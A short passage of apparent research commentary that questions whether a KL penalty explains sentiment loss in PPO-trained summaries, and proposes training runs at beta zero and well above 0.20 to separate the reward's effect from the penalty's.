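But their comparison of training methods does not fit this explanation well. They report that the supervised model lost the least sentiment and the PPO model lost the most. A very strong KL penalty would keep the PPO model almost identical to the supervised one, so the loss of sentiment would have to shrink again at some higher $\beta$. The learned reward may therefore push the summaries towards a neutral tone, with the penalty changing how this happens within the range they tested. Training one model on the same reward with $\beta$ at zero, and another with $\beta$ far above 0.20, would help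 separate the two effects.
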